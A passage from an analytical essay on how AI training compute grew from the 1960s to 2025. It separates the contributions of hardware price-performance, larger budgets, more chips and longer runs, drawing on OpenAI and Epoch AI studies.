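| 1987 | 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP | $10,000, 1 MIPS | 2.5 days | $34 |
| 1997 | 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP | $3,000, 100 MIPS | 30 hours | $5 |

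Training compute rose about 270,000-fold in these 32 years, while the cost of a run stayed between about $5 and $50. Until the late 1980s, the growth came from longer runs, which became affordable because an hour on a 1-MIPS machine got cheaper. After that, it came from faster machines. AI computers had reached 1,000 MIPS by 2000, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*. At that speed, a run on the fitted line for that year would have taken less than ten hours and cost about $2.

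On these figures, the hardware share from 1965 to 1997 is about 102%. Adjusting for inflation would raise it. However, Moravec's prices are rough, and his 1998 article gives "a few million dollars" for a 1960s machine instead of $10 million. Starting from $3 million lowers the share to about 92%.

The individual costs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. NETtalk cost about ten times as much as the table's entry for 1987, because it ran on a minicomputer rather than a cheaper workstation. Some researchers also had far more than 1 MIPS. According to a commentary on Moravec's article, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, AI researchers seem to have used Connection Machines, a line of highly parallel computers, before 1990. If such machines had trained many of the milestone systems, the true costs would be higher and the share would be less certain.

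Even so, machine prices support the general result. Hardware's share of the growth from 1952 to 2010 is about 90% to 130% on the central estimates, or 70% to 175% allowing for uncertainty in the compute trend. "Hardware alone" fairly describes the growth if it means that budgets per run did not rise much; they may well have fallen.

### Why budgets stayed small

OpenAI suggested that growth was slow before 2012 probably because researchers were limited in how much compute they could use and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments. It offered no evidence on how much each limit contributed.

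The first cause fits the way researchers worked. NETtalk and TD-Gammon each ran on a single computer. By the late 1980s a typical run on the fitted line already took days, and a run ten times larger would have taken most of a month on the same workstation. Using ten workstations instead would have required a way to divide the training among them. A researcher training on one machine could reach the longest run they were willing to wait for well before they ran out of money.

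Small datasets also limited the compute that a run could use, though more data was sometimes available. NETtalk's 1,024 words came from two pages of a child's transcribed speech, and further passes would have brought little benefit once the network was getting 95% of the sounds right. More text would have helped with new words, since the network scored only 78% on another 439 words from the same child. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained on a pocket dictionary, but they wrote that their computational resources had limited them to small networks. TD-Gammon had no shortage of data because it generated its own games, yet OpenAI still counts it among the systems that roughly followed Moore's law.

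Computers much larger than those used for AI existed throughout the period. Moravec estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs barely changed. In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Their owners needed them for scientific calculations that nothing cheaper could do, and few would have been willing to commit such an expensive machine to an AI experiment.

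Computer chess was an exception. Because it brought sponsors publicity, IBM, Cray, AT&T and other companies lent their best machines or paid for special ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, thousands of times more than an ordinary AI program had. Most of that power was used to search for moves during play, so it hardly counts as training compute, but the sponsorship shows that companies would pay for large computers when they expected something in return.

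Commercial use did not always lead to larger training runs. LeNet-5, a neural network for recognising handwritten characters, is also in OpenAI's slow-growing group. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998) describes a cheque-reading system that used networks of this type and processed several million cheques a day. An owner has little reason to pay for a larger training run when a model already does its job well enough.

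Moravec thought researchers kept using 1-MIPS computers mainly from necessity, but partly from habit and a belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. A more charitable explanation, given in the commentary on his article, is that many researchers deliberately avoided problems that seemed to need a lot of computing, such as image analysis and speech recognition. They chose problems where they thought progress depended on how much knowledge their programs contained, and a faster computer would have been of limited use for those.

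Funding for AI rose and fell sharply in these decades. In Moravec's account, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 helped sustain American funding in the 1960s. Military support declined after the Vietnam War, and the major laboratories worked with ageing equipment through the 1970s. OpenAI nevertheless found that booms and "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply, had only a small effect on training compute.

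One reason may be that funding affected the number of researchers more than the size of their experiments. When funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, more research groups shared it, and each could still spend only a modest amount on computers. When funding was low, falling prices gave researchers more computing for each dollar.

The compute trends in the two studies would also not reflect a spending boom in other kinds of AI. OpenAI counted only systems that learn through training, so it left out expert systems, which apply rules written by people. OpenAI acknowledged that expert systems attracted substantial investment before 2012.

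## 2010 to 2018: graphics processors, parallel training and larger budgets

From about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every six months instead of every 21 months, but GPU speed per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 a year, more slowly than the factor of 1.84 that Nordhaus found for computers between 1995 and 2006. The acceleration began partly because researchers moved their training from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs, which they could do only once. After that, growth came mostly from using more GPUs at a time and spending more on them.

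### The move to GPUs

A CPU has a few fast cores, while a GPU has many slower ones that work side by side. Nvidia's GTX 280, a graphics card for desktop computers, had 240 cores. Training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication, which can be split into thousands of small calculations that run at the same time.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared this card with a dual-core CPU running well-optimised software. The GPU trained deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered network, 12 to 72 times as fast, with the greatest gain for the largest networks. For a network with 45 million adjustable weights, the GPU processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The speed-up was only about tenfold for networks that divided an image into overlapping patches, because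 these required many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones. Sparse coding, another method, ran 5 to 15 times as fast on the GPU, partly because of a new algorithm.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of card and trained networks 40 times as fast as on a CPU. Their most accurate network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train, which would have been about six months on the CPU. It misread 0.35% of the test images, a lower error rate than any earlier published system had achieved, although the training algorithm was decades old.

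Adding more CPUs was a poor substitute for GPUs. Each update to a deep belief network depends on the one before, so separate machines cannot easily compute the updates in parallel. Cireşan and colleagues also pointed to the delays that occur when computers in a cluster exchange results. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections that Google trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls this approach "scaling out" and the use of GPUs "scaling up". AlexNet, also from 2012, took less than a week to train on two graphics cards. The two networks did different tasks, but few university groups could have gained access to 1,000 machines.

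GPUs were fast enough to be useful before most researchers could program them. Until 2007, a programmer had to rewrite a calculation as a series of graphics operations. A few groups did this for neural networks from 2005, with modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs, but a poorly written program could still run far below the card's full speed. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the job took 20 milliseconds, and 99.5% of that time was spent moving data to and from the card. They avoided most of this delay by keeping the network's weights in the card's memory throughout training.

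The switch to GPUs could not have sustained rapid growth for long, because a laboratory could gain from it only once. A 40-fold speed-up equals 5.3 doublings, or two and a half years of growth at one doubling every 5.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began to grow faster but did not jump, as it would have if everyone had switched to GPUs at once and kept their runs as long as before. Laboratories probably switched at different times, and some probably used the extra speed to finish sooner. Sevilla and colleagues start the new period in 2010 partly because they consider GPU training of large models already common by then, whereas OpenAI describes it as uncommon before 2012. The choice of start date hardly affects the growth rate, with a doubling time of 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012.

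### From one GPU to hundreds

OpenAI's 2018 analysis divides the following years into stages according to how many chips a large training run used.

| Period | GPUs in a run | Rated speed of each, operations a second | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 2 trillion | 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 2014–2016 | 10 to 100 | 5 to 10 trillion | 9 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP |

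In the first stage, few developers had the software and equipment to train on many GPUs. In the second stage, developers had both, but splitting each batch of examples among more chips brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of larger runs.

At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the number of GPUs grew about 11-fold from one stage to the next, the speed of each GPU grew fivefold, and training compute grew 100-fold. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for longer runs. On a logarithmic scale, the number of GPUs accounts for about 52% of the growth in compute, chip speed for 35% and duration for 13%. These percentages are rough because the ranges are round numbers.

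From 2016, developers trained with much larger batches and used methods that divide easily into separate jobs. In architecture search, a program proposes many designs for a network, trains each one and uses the results to propose better designs. Each design is trained independently, so the GPUs need to exchange little data. Expert iteration, the method behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, alternates between searching for strong moves and training a network to predict them. The program plays against itself to produce its training data, and many games can run at once.

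Hardware changed too: Google built tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks.

### AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search

OpenAI published the number of chips, their speed and the training time for several systems, so the three sources of growth can be separated. Each compute estimate below is the product of these figures and the share of rated speed that OpenAI assumed the run achieved, which was 50% for Deep Speech 2 and 33% for the others.

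| System | Task | GPUs | Rated speed of each, operations a second | Days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Image recognition | 2 | 1.58 trillion | 5.5 | 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Seq2Seq, 2014 | Translation | 8 | 3.5 trillion | 10 | 8.0 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Deep Speech 2, 2015 | Speech recognition | 16 | 6 trillion | 5 | 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Xception, 2016 | Image recognition | 60 | 8.5 trillion | 30 | 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
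| Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | Designing networks | 800 | 4.2 trillion | 28 | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP |

Google's Neural Architecture Search project used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. Its chips were 2.7 times as fast, it used 400 times as many of them, and it ran for 5.1 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, chip speed accounts for 11% of the increase, the number of chips for 70% and duration for 19%.

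Comparing two training runs does not establish a trend, and each factor's share of the growth depends on which runs are compared. From AlexNet to Xception, compute rose about 880-fold, with the number of chips accounting for 50% of the increase, chip speed for 25% and training duration for 25%. Google's much larger project used slower chips than Xception did, so it depended more on having many of them.

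Neural Architecture Search is also an unusual training run because it trained 12,800 small networks, each with about a third of the compute that AlexNet needed. Counting only the largest network would show no growth since 2012. OpenAI counted the whole search because it produced the result.

The comparison assumes that both projects ran their GPUs at the same fraction of rated speed. OpenAI also counted the operations in each project directly, and by that count compute rose about 4,100-fold instead of 5,400-fold. The difference suggests that the 800 GPUs reached about 23% of their rated speed and AlexNet's two about 31%, though errors in the estimates could explain the gap.

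These shares are based on chip speed and leave out price. AlexNet ran on gaming cards, while Neural Architecture Search ran on data-centre GPUs, for which Nvidia charges a large premium. In its 2023 cost study, Epoch AI found that the data-centre GPUs in its sample delivered on average about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the general GPU trend, while gaming cards kept pace with it. The trend improved about 3.2-fold in the four years between the two projects. If the premium was average, speed per dollar rose about 1.3-fold from one project to the other, and hardware's share of the growth in compute was about 3% instead of 11%. With a higher premium, the share could be negative.

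Most of the increase would therefore come from spending. If a card lasts two years, running two cards for 5.5 days uses up 1.5% of the value of one card, or $7.50 for a $500 card. Running the 800 GPUs for 28 days uses up the value of about 31 cards. Spending rose 2,000-fold, even before counting the higher price of each card.

### Why estimates of growth differ

OpenAI reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues, using 98 systems from 2010 to 2022, found that it doubled every 5.6 months, or grew 4.4-fold a year. Over five years, compute would grow 200,000-fold at the first rate and 1,700-fold at the second.

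According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's analysis used 15 systems, selected partly because they used a lot of compute for their time. The largest, AlphaGo Zero, used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet. The two systems are 61 months apart, which gives a doubling time of about 3.4 months. Ending the comparison a year earlier, at Neural Architecture Search, gives 4.0 months, and ending it at Xception gives 5.0. An unusually high value near the end of a period similarly makes a fitted line steeper, and the effect is larger in a small sample.

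Sevilla and colleagues looked for the source of the gap by refitting the trend in their own data over the years OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero. With all 31 of their systems from those years, the doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Leaving out seven exceptionally large systems lengthened it to 4.5 months. Extending the period to February 2022, with the large systems included, lengthened it to 5.7 months. The gap therefore seems to come more from the date OpenAI's data end than from its small sample.

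The years after AlphaZero alone give a doubling time of 4.5 months. Training compute thus appears to have grown faster in each part of the period than over the whole, which is possible because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first line reaches about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19. This gap exists because the AlphaGo systems raised the end of the first line, not because typical training runs shrank by a factor of 20 that month.

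Starting from a high outlier makes growth look slower. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that growth had stalled after 2018, with a doubling time of more than two years. He noted that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest systems as a separate group. In their main result, training compute for ordinary milestone systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. Training compute for 16 very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, started two to three orders of magnitude higher and doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). The researchers suggest that large companies could pay for training runs well above the previous trend.

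The separate group of large models is partly a product of how the researchers defined it. They first picked out the large models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their selection. The logarithm of a model's compute had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. The researchers write that they are not confident in the distinction. The data also fit a single trend in which compute grew quickly until the end of 2017 and more slowly afterwards.

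The 9.9-month doubling time may understate how quickly training compute grew for the largest models. Epoch AI notes in its cost study that the AlphaGo systems used so much more compute than other models that later large models look modest by comparison. The largest models also cannot grow more slowly than ordinary ones indefinitely, because the ordinary ones would overtake them.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and defined the frontier more simply, as the ten largest models at any time. From 2010 to June 2020, training compute for these models grew by a factor of 6.9 a year, more than twice the factor of 3.2 for notable models in general. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master out of some of its fits. Unlike most modern systems, they used most of their training compute to simulate games to produce data.

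### What the runs cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated the cost of 124 systems from their compute. The first of its two methods took speed per dollar from the general GPU trend at each system's release date. Costs estimated this way grew by 0.51 OOM a year from 2009 to 2022 (90% interval 0.45 to 0.57).

For 48 of the systems, Epoch AI knew which Nvidia GPU the developers had used and could divide its actual peak speed by its price. This second method showed training costs growing by 0.44 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year (0.34 to 0.52). The cost estimates were about twice as high as under the first method, largely because of the premium on data-centre GPUs. Growth was slower because the sample was smaller, since the first method also gives 0.44 OOM a year for those 48 systems. Combining the two results gives growth of 0.49 OOM, or about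 3.1 times, a year.

Rounding explains most of the gap between the fitted 0.51 and the 0.58 that comes from subtracting the two published trends. A doubling time of 5.6 months is 0.65 OOM a year, which Sevilla and colleagues rounded to 0.7. Subtracting 0.12 for price-performance from 0.65 leaves 0.53. The remaining 0.02 probably comes from the choice of systems, since the cost study included newer models and some with very little compute that Sevilla and colleagues had left out.

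The agreement between the two methods does not independently confirm the split between hardware and spending. The first method divides compute by the price-performance trend, so its result must be close to the difference between the growth rates of compute and price-performance. The second uses real chips and prices but still starts from estimated compute. Neither method uses developers' accounts or invoices.

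Training costs grew at about the same rate before and after the very large models appeared. They rose by 0.55 OOM a year up to August 2015 and by 0.44 OOM a year from September 2015, but the uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap. Costs for the most expensive models after 2015 grew by only about 0.2 OOM a year, though this estimate starts from the AlphaGo systems and has the same weakness as the 9.9-month doubling time.

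Spending levels are much less certain than growth rates. Epoch AI put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero at $1.5 million, about 5,000 times the typical training cost at the time. Another estimate, based on hourly chip rental prices, was $35 million. A magazine report gave the same figure for the hardware used to develop the program, but that hardware could also be used for other projects. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, and that each run's share of this cost was much lower.

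Training an ordinary system cost so little that budgets could triple every year for eight years without reaching a sum that a research group would notice. The line fitted to Epoch AI's estimates starts at two cents in June 2009 and reaches a few hundred dollars at the end of 2017. Two cents is too low for any system trained on CPUs, because the method prices every run as if it had used a GPU, but even 40 times that amount would have been less than a dollar.

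Epoch AI's 2024 analysis suggests a related explanation for the fast growth up to about 2018: a "compute overhang", in which experiments used far less computing power than was already available. Once developers saw that larger networks performed better, they could expand quickly by using small but fast-growing clusters of GPUs. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but the low costs and the late arrival of software for GPUs are both consistent with it. If it is right, much of the growth that the split attributes to spending came from developers learning to use money and machines already available to them.

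### Hardware's share

The table shows the hardware share if price-performance grows 1.32 times a year, the rate from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, or 1.41 times a year, the MIT group's rate for 16-bit speed per dollar.

| Estimate of compute growth | Growth a year | Doubling time | Hardware share at 1.32 | Hardware share at 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months | 11% | 14% |
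| Epoch AI, ten largest models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times | 4.3 months | 14% | 18% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months | 19% | 23% |
| Epoch AI, notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 times | 7.2 months | 24% | 29% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models, 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months | 33% | 41% |

Hardware accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth, with a reasonable range of 14% to 29%. The lower figures in the first row depend heavily on using AlphaGo Zero as an end point, and the higher figures in the last row depend heavily on using the AlphaGo systems as a starting point. Uncertainty about compute affects the estimate more than uncertainty about price-performance does.

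These shares leave out two one-off changes. The price-performance trends cover only GPUs, so they exclude the gain from replacing CPUs. If every system in 2010 had run on a CPU and every system in 2018 on a GPU that was 40 times as fast for the same price, the switch would have added 0.2 OOM a year to hardware's contribution. Across all the systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data, this would raise the hardware share from 19% to about half. But GPUs were already in use by 2010, and Raina and colleagues used one to train the earliest system in Epoch AI's cost study. If only a quarter of the systems still had to switch, the switch would have added 0.05 OOM a year, and the hardware share would be about 26%.

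The move from gaming cards to data-centre GPUs, by contrast, slowed growth because it cut speed per dollar by a factor of 2.5. Spread over the same eight years, that loss subtracts 0.05 OOM a year if all developers made the move, enough to cancel the gain from a quarter of them giving up CPUs. Part of the higher price probably paid for faster connections between chips, which a run on hundreds of GPUs needs but a chip's rated speed does not include.

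## Since 2018: the largest training runs

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed around 2018 but remained much faster than improvement in hardware. Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute for frontier models, the ten largest at any time, had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since then (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Hardware price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so most of the growth in compute still came from larger budgets. Epoch AI could also divide the growth among faster chips, more chips and longer runs, because enough developers of these models published how many chips they used and for how long.

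### Growth rates

The slowdown in compute growth probably began between October 2016 and August 2019. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 4.2 times a year from 2018, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year.

Training compute for language models grew faster because they started further behind. For notable language models, it rose 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5.0 times a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3) in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, once they had caught up with the largest models of any kind. Epoch AI summarised its results for all these groups as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

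It checked the summary by extrapolating from GPT-3. Growth of 4 times a year predicts a largest model of 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test, since GPT-4 was already in the data behind the trend. A forecaster with data only up to June 2020 would have had to choose between the growth rate for notable models, 3.2 times a year, which predicts 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rate for frontier models, 6.9 times a year, which predicts 7 × 10^25.

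In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard showed training compute for frontier language models growing by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI now defined frontier models as the five largest. The total increase on this trend is about 10,000-fold, equivalent to 5.7 years of growth at the central rate.

The table lists some of the models that set records, with Epoch AI's estimates of their compute.

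| Model | Type | Published | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Image recognition | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP |
| AlphaStar | Game playing | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GPT-3 | Language | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PaLM | Language | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | Language | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gemini Ultra | Language | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
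| Grok 4 | Language | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.6 a year from ResNeXt to xAI's language model Grok 4. It grew more slowly from GPT-3 to Grok 4, by a factor of 4.2 a year, partly because GPT-3's training run was large for its time.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

To find out where the growth came from, Epoch AI took models released from 2018 onward that were among the ten largest at release. It fitted separate exponential trends to chip speed, number of chips and training time. It then refitted the trends to 500 random samples of the models, drawn with repeats allowed, to see how much the trends varied.

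| Source of growth | Growth a year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 2.0 years | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 16 months | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 20 months | 33% |

The shares are logarithmic, as in the two-way split. Over six years at these rates, chips become 8 times as fast, and a training run uses 23 times as many of them and lasts 13 times as long.

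The product of the three rates is growth by a factor of about 3.65 a year, while the trend fitted directly to training compute gives 4.17. Over five years, the gap compounds to a factor of about two. It arises because developers disclose different figures. A company may name its chip but not say how many it used, so Epoch AI had to fit each trend to a somewhat different set of models. If every model had all three figures, the slopes of the three logarithmic lines would add up exactly to the slope for their product. When Epoch AI used only the models with complete figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, and the difference from 4.17 was not statistically significant.

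Epoch AI divided each factor by the sum of the three, so the shares add up to 100% even though the factors don't explain all of the growth. If the shares are measured against growth of 4.17 instead, chip speed accounts for 24%, the number of chips for 37% and training time for 30%, with 9% unexplained. Rising utilisation could explain much of that 9%, but Epoch AI had too little data on it to include it as a fourth factor.

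The results changed little when Epoch AI used the five or fifteen largest models. The biggest difference was in the top five, where the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2019 also made little difference. Starting in 2017 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, which would bring its share to about a third if the other two rates stayed the same. A plausible reason is that the earlier start includes models trained without Tensor Cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

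Other data suggest slower growth in the number of chips. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman compares the 800 GPUs of Google's Neural Architecture Search project with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. That is growth of about 1.5 times a year, but the Google project used far more chips than other runs of its time.

Chip speed advances in steps, so its share of compute growth varies a lot depending on which models are compared. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released two years later, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100. At the midpoints of these ranges, and with equal utilisation,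 compute rose about tenfold. Chip speed accounted for 48% of the increase, the number of chips for 41% and training time for 11%. OpenAI moved up one generation of chips between these models, and a pair of models trained on the same chip would show no contribution from chip speed.

### What the runs cost

The three-way division uses chip speed rather than price-performance, so it does not show how much of the growth came from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at the time of its release.

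They began with the price of each chip and added the rest of the server and the network that connects the servers. They then assumed that this hardware loses value at the rate at which GPU price-performance improves, 0.14 OOM a year, because an old chip is worth less when a new one does the same work for less money. A chip bought a year before training starts is worth 72% of its price at the start. The run is charged for the value the hardware loses while it lasts:

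hardware cost ≈ value at the start × years of use × 0.32

A chip that costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, is worth about $21,700 if it is a year old when training starts. Ninety days of training use up 8% of that value, or about $1,700. Electricity is an additional cost and averages 9% of the total. The chips themselves make up only 44%, so most of the total is spent on things not included in a chip's price.

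By this method, the cost of a run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs estimated from cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth rate also changed little under other reasonable assumptions about depreciation.

The growth estimate changed more when Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's TPUs. Google does not sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate its cost per chip, which they put at about $5,000, roughly half the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Among the 22 models trained on other hardware, growth was 3.0 times a year (2.4 to 3.7).

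These rates exclude the pay of research staff, which Cottier and colleagues estimated separately for four models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is therefore wrong to cite staff pay as part of the reason its own rate for supercomputer hardware, 1.9, is lower than the 2.4. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of buying the hardware for each run, rather than just the value used up during the run, and found that it grew 2.5 times a year. The two studies probably differ because they cover different machines.

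Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a higher rate, with training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, but it does not give a period, method or interval. This rate lies within the interval for models trained without TPUs. The estimates for GPT-4.5 range from $130 million to $1.2 billion, which is too wide to show which rate is better. If GPT-4 cost about $80 million at rental prices, twice the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for hardware and energy, two years of growth would bring the cost to about $460 million at 2.4 times a year, or about $980 million at 3.5 times a year.

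With compute growing by a factor of 5 a year and costs by a factor of 3.5, each dollar must buy about 1.43 times as many operations every year. Hardware's share of the growth in compute is then 22%.

| Growth in compute | Evidence on hardware | Hardware growth a year | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65 times | Chip speed, three-factor study | 1.41 times | 27% |
| 4.17 times | Chip speed, three-factor study | 1.41 times | 24% |
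| 4.2 times | Cost growth of 2.4, Cottier and colleagues | 1.75 times | 39% |
| 4.2 times | Cost growth of 3.0, without TPUs | 1.40 times | 23% |
| 5 times | Cost growth of 3.5, Epoch AI's dashboard | 1.43 times | 22% |
| 5 times | GPU price-performance at 16 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.41 times | 21% |

The 39% hardware share appears to result from a mismatch between a compute trend that leaves out the two AlphaGo systems and a cost trend that begins in 2015. In an earlier version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000, more than any other model of its time, which flattens the cost trend. If the compute trend also includes the AlphaGo systems, it falls to 3.3 times a year and the hardware share falls to 27%.

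The three-factor study and the dashboard's cost figure use different evidence about hardware but give almost the same yearly rates of hardware progress, 1.41 and 1.43. The hardware shares of 27% and 22% differ mainly because they refer to different rates of compute growth. The yearly rates agree partly because the two-way split counts more chips and longer runs as spending, leaving only chip speed as hardware progress. Both results also come from Epoch AI's estimates of the same kind of model, so any error in those estimates would affect both.

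The rest seems to be luck, since chip speed normally grows faster than price-performance. If the chips in these runs became 15% more expensive each year, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs did, speed per dollar grew only about 1.23 times a year, and hardware's share in the three-factor study falls from 27% to 16%. The figure of 1.43 can be higher because it reflects everything that makes an operation cheaper, including better utilisation and any use of chips that a company makes for itself. It is also sensitive to rounding and to errors in the compute trend. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, hardware's share would be 10% with compute growing 4 times a year and 30% with compute growing 6 times.

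### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer training time accounted for about a third of the growth, and it has a practical limit. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting later leaves less time for training but lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms, which largely have to be chosen before training begins. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate of g a year, the best length for the run is 1/g years.

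Epoch AI later updated the rates to 1.35 times a year for price-performance and 3 times for algorithms. Their natural logarithms add up to 1.40, and the reciprocal gives a longest worthwhile run of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a 12-month run could start a month later and keep the same end date. The run would lose a twelfth of its training time, but the hardware and algorithms would be about 12% better, so the result would be 3% better. Delaying a six-month run by a month would bring the same 12% improvement but lose a sixth of the training time, so the result would be 6% worse.

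Algorithmic progress is the main reason to keep training runs short. If better hardware were the only reason to wait before starting a run, the best length would be more than three years. The interval for the longest sensible run is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2x to 6x per year.

Training time for the five largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, somewhat more slowly than in the three-factor study. At that pace, runs will reach 8.6 months in about May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). The trend implies a training time of about four months in early 2025, in the middle of the range for GPT-4.5.

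Rising budgets could lower the limit on training time. A developer who expects more money next year has another reason to wait, unless it can add new chips to a run already in progress. Epoch AI thinks this is possible with some engineering work, so it left budget growth out of its 8.6-month figure. But in May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add chips but cannot change its algorithms. Rising budgets still shorten the best run in this case, because chips added late are used only briefly and with outdated algorithms. With their 2022 rates, the best length falls from 1.2 years to 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's newer rates, and spending on chips growing 3.5 times a year, the same formula gives about 6.4 months. Training time would have reached that length in mid-2026.

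A developer with other reasons to exceed the limit would lose little, since on the newer rates a full-year run produces only about 6% less than the best run. Other considerations favour shorter runs. Developers who rent their chips can wait and then use many of them briefly, and uncertainty about future progress makes it risky to commit hardware for long. Large runs are also hard to keep going. When Meta trained its language model OPT, hardware failures prevented it from training for more than a day or two without someone stepping in.

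If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and would double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. The three-factor rates give a sharper slowdown, to 2.4 times a year, because training time grew faster in that study and total growth was lower. Hardware's share of growth would rise to about 28% on the first set of figures and 40% on the second, even though hardware would be improving no faster.

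Developers could make up the difference with more chips, by building large clusters faster or by spreading a run across several sites. The run itself would cost about the same as a longer one on fewer chips, but the company would have to buy or rent more machines at once instead of using the ones it already has for longer. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the hardware value that the run used up.

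### After early 2025

Few developers of closed models disclose their training compute, and evidence is scarce after early 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is the largest published. It fits the earlier trend, since fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would give the same figure for July 2025, but it is uncertain. Transformer reports a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious and notes that other estimates were closer to 10^26.

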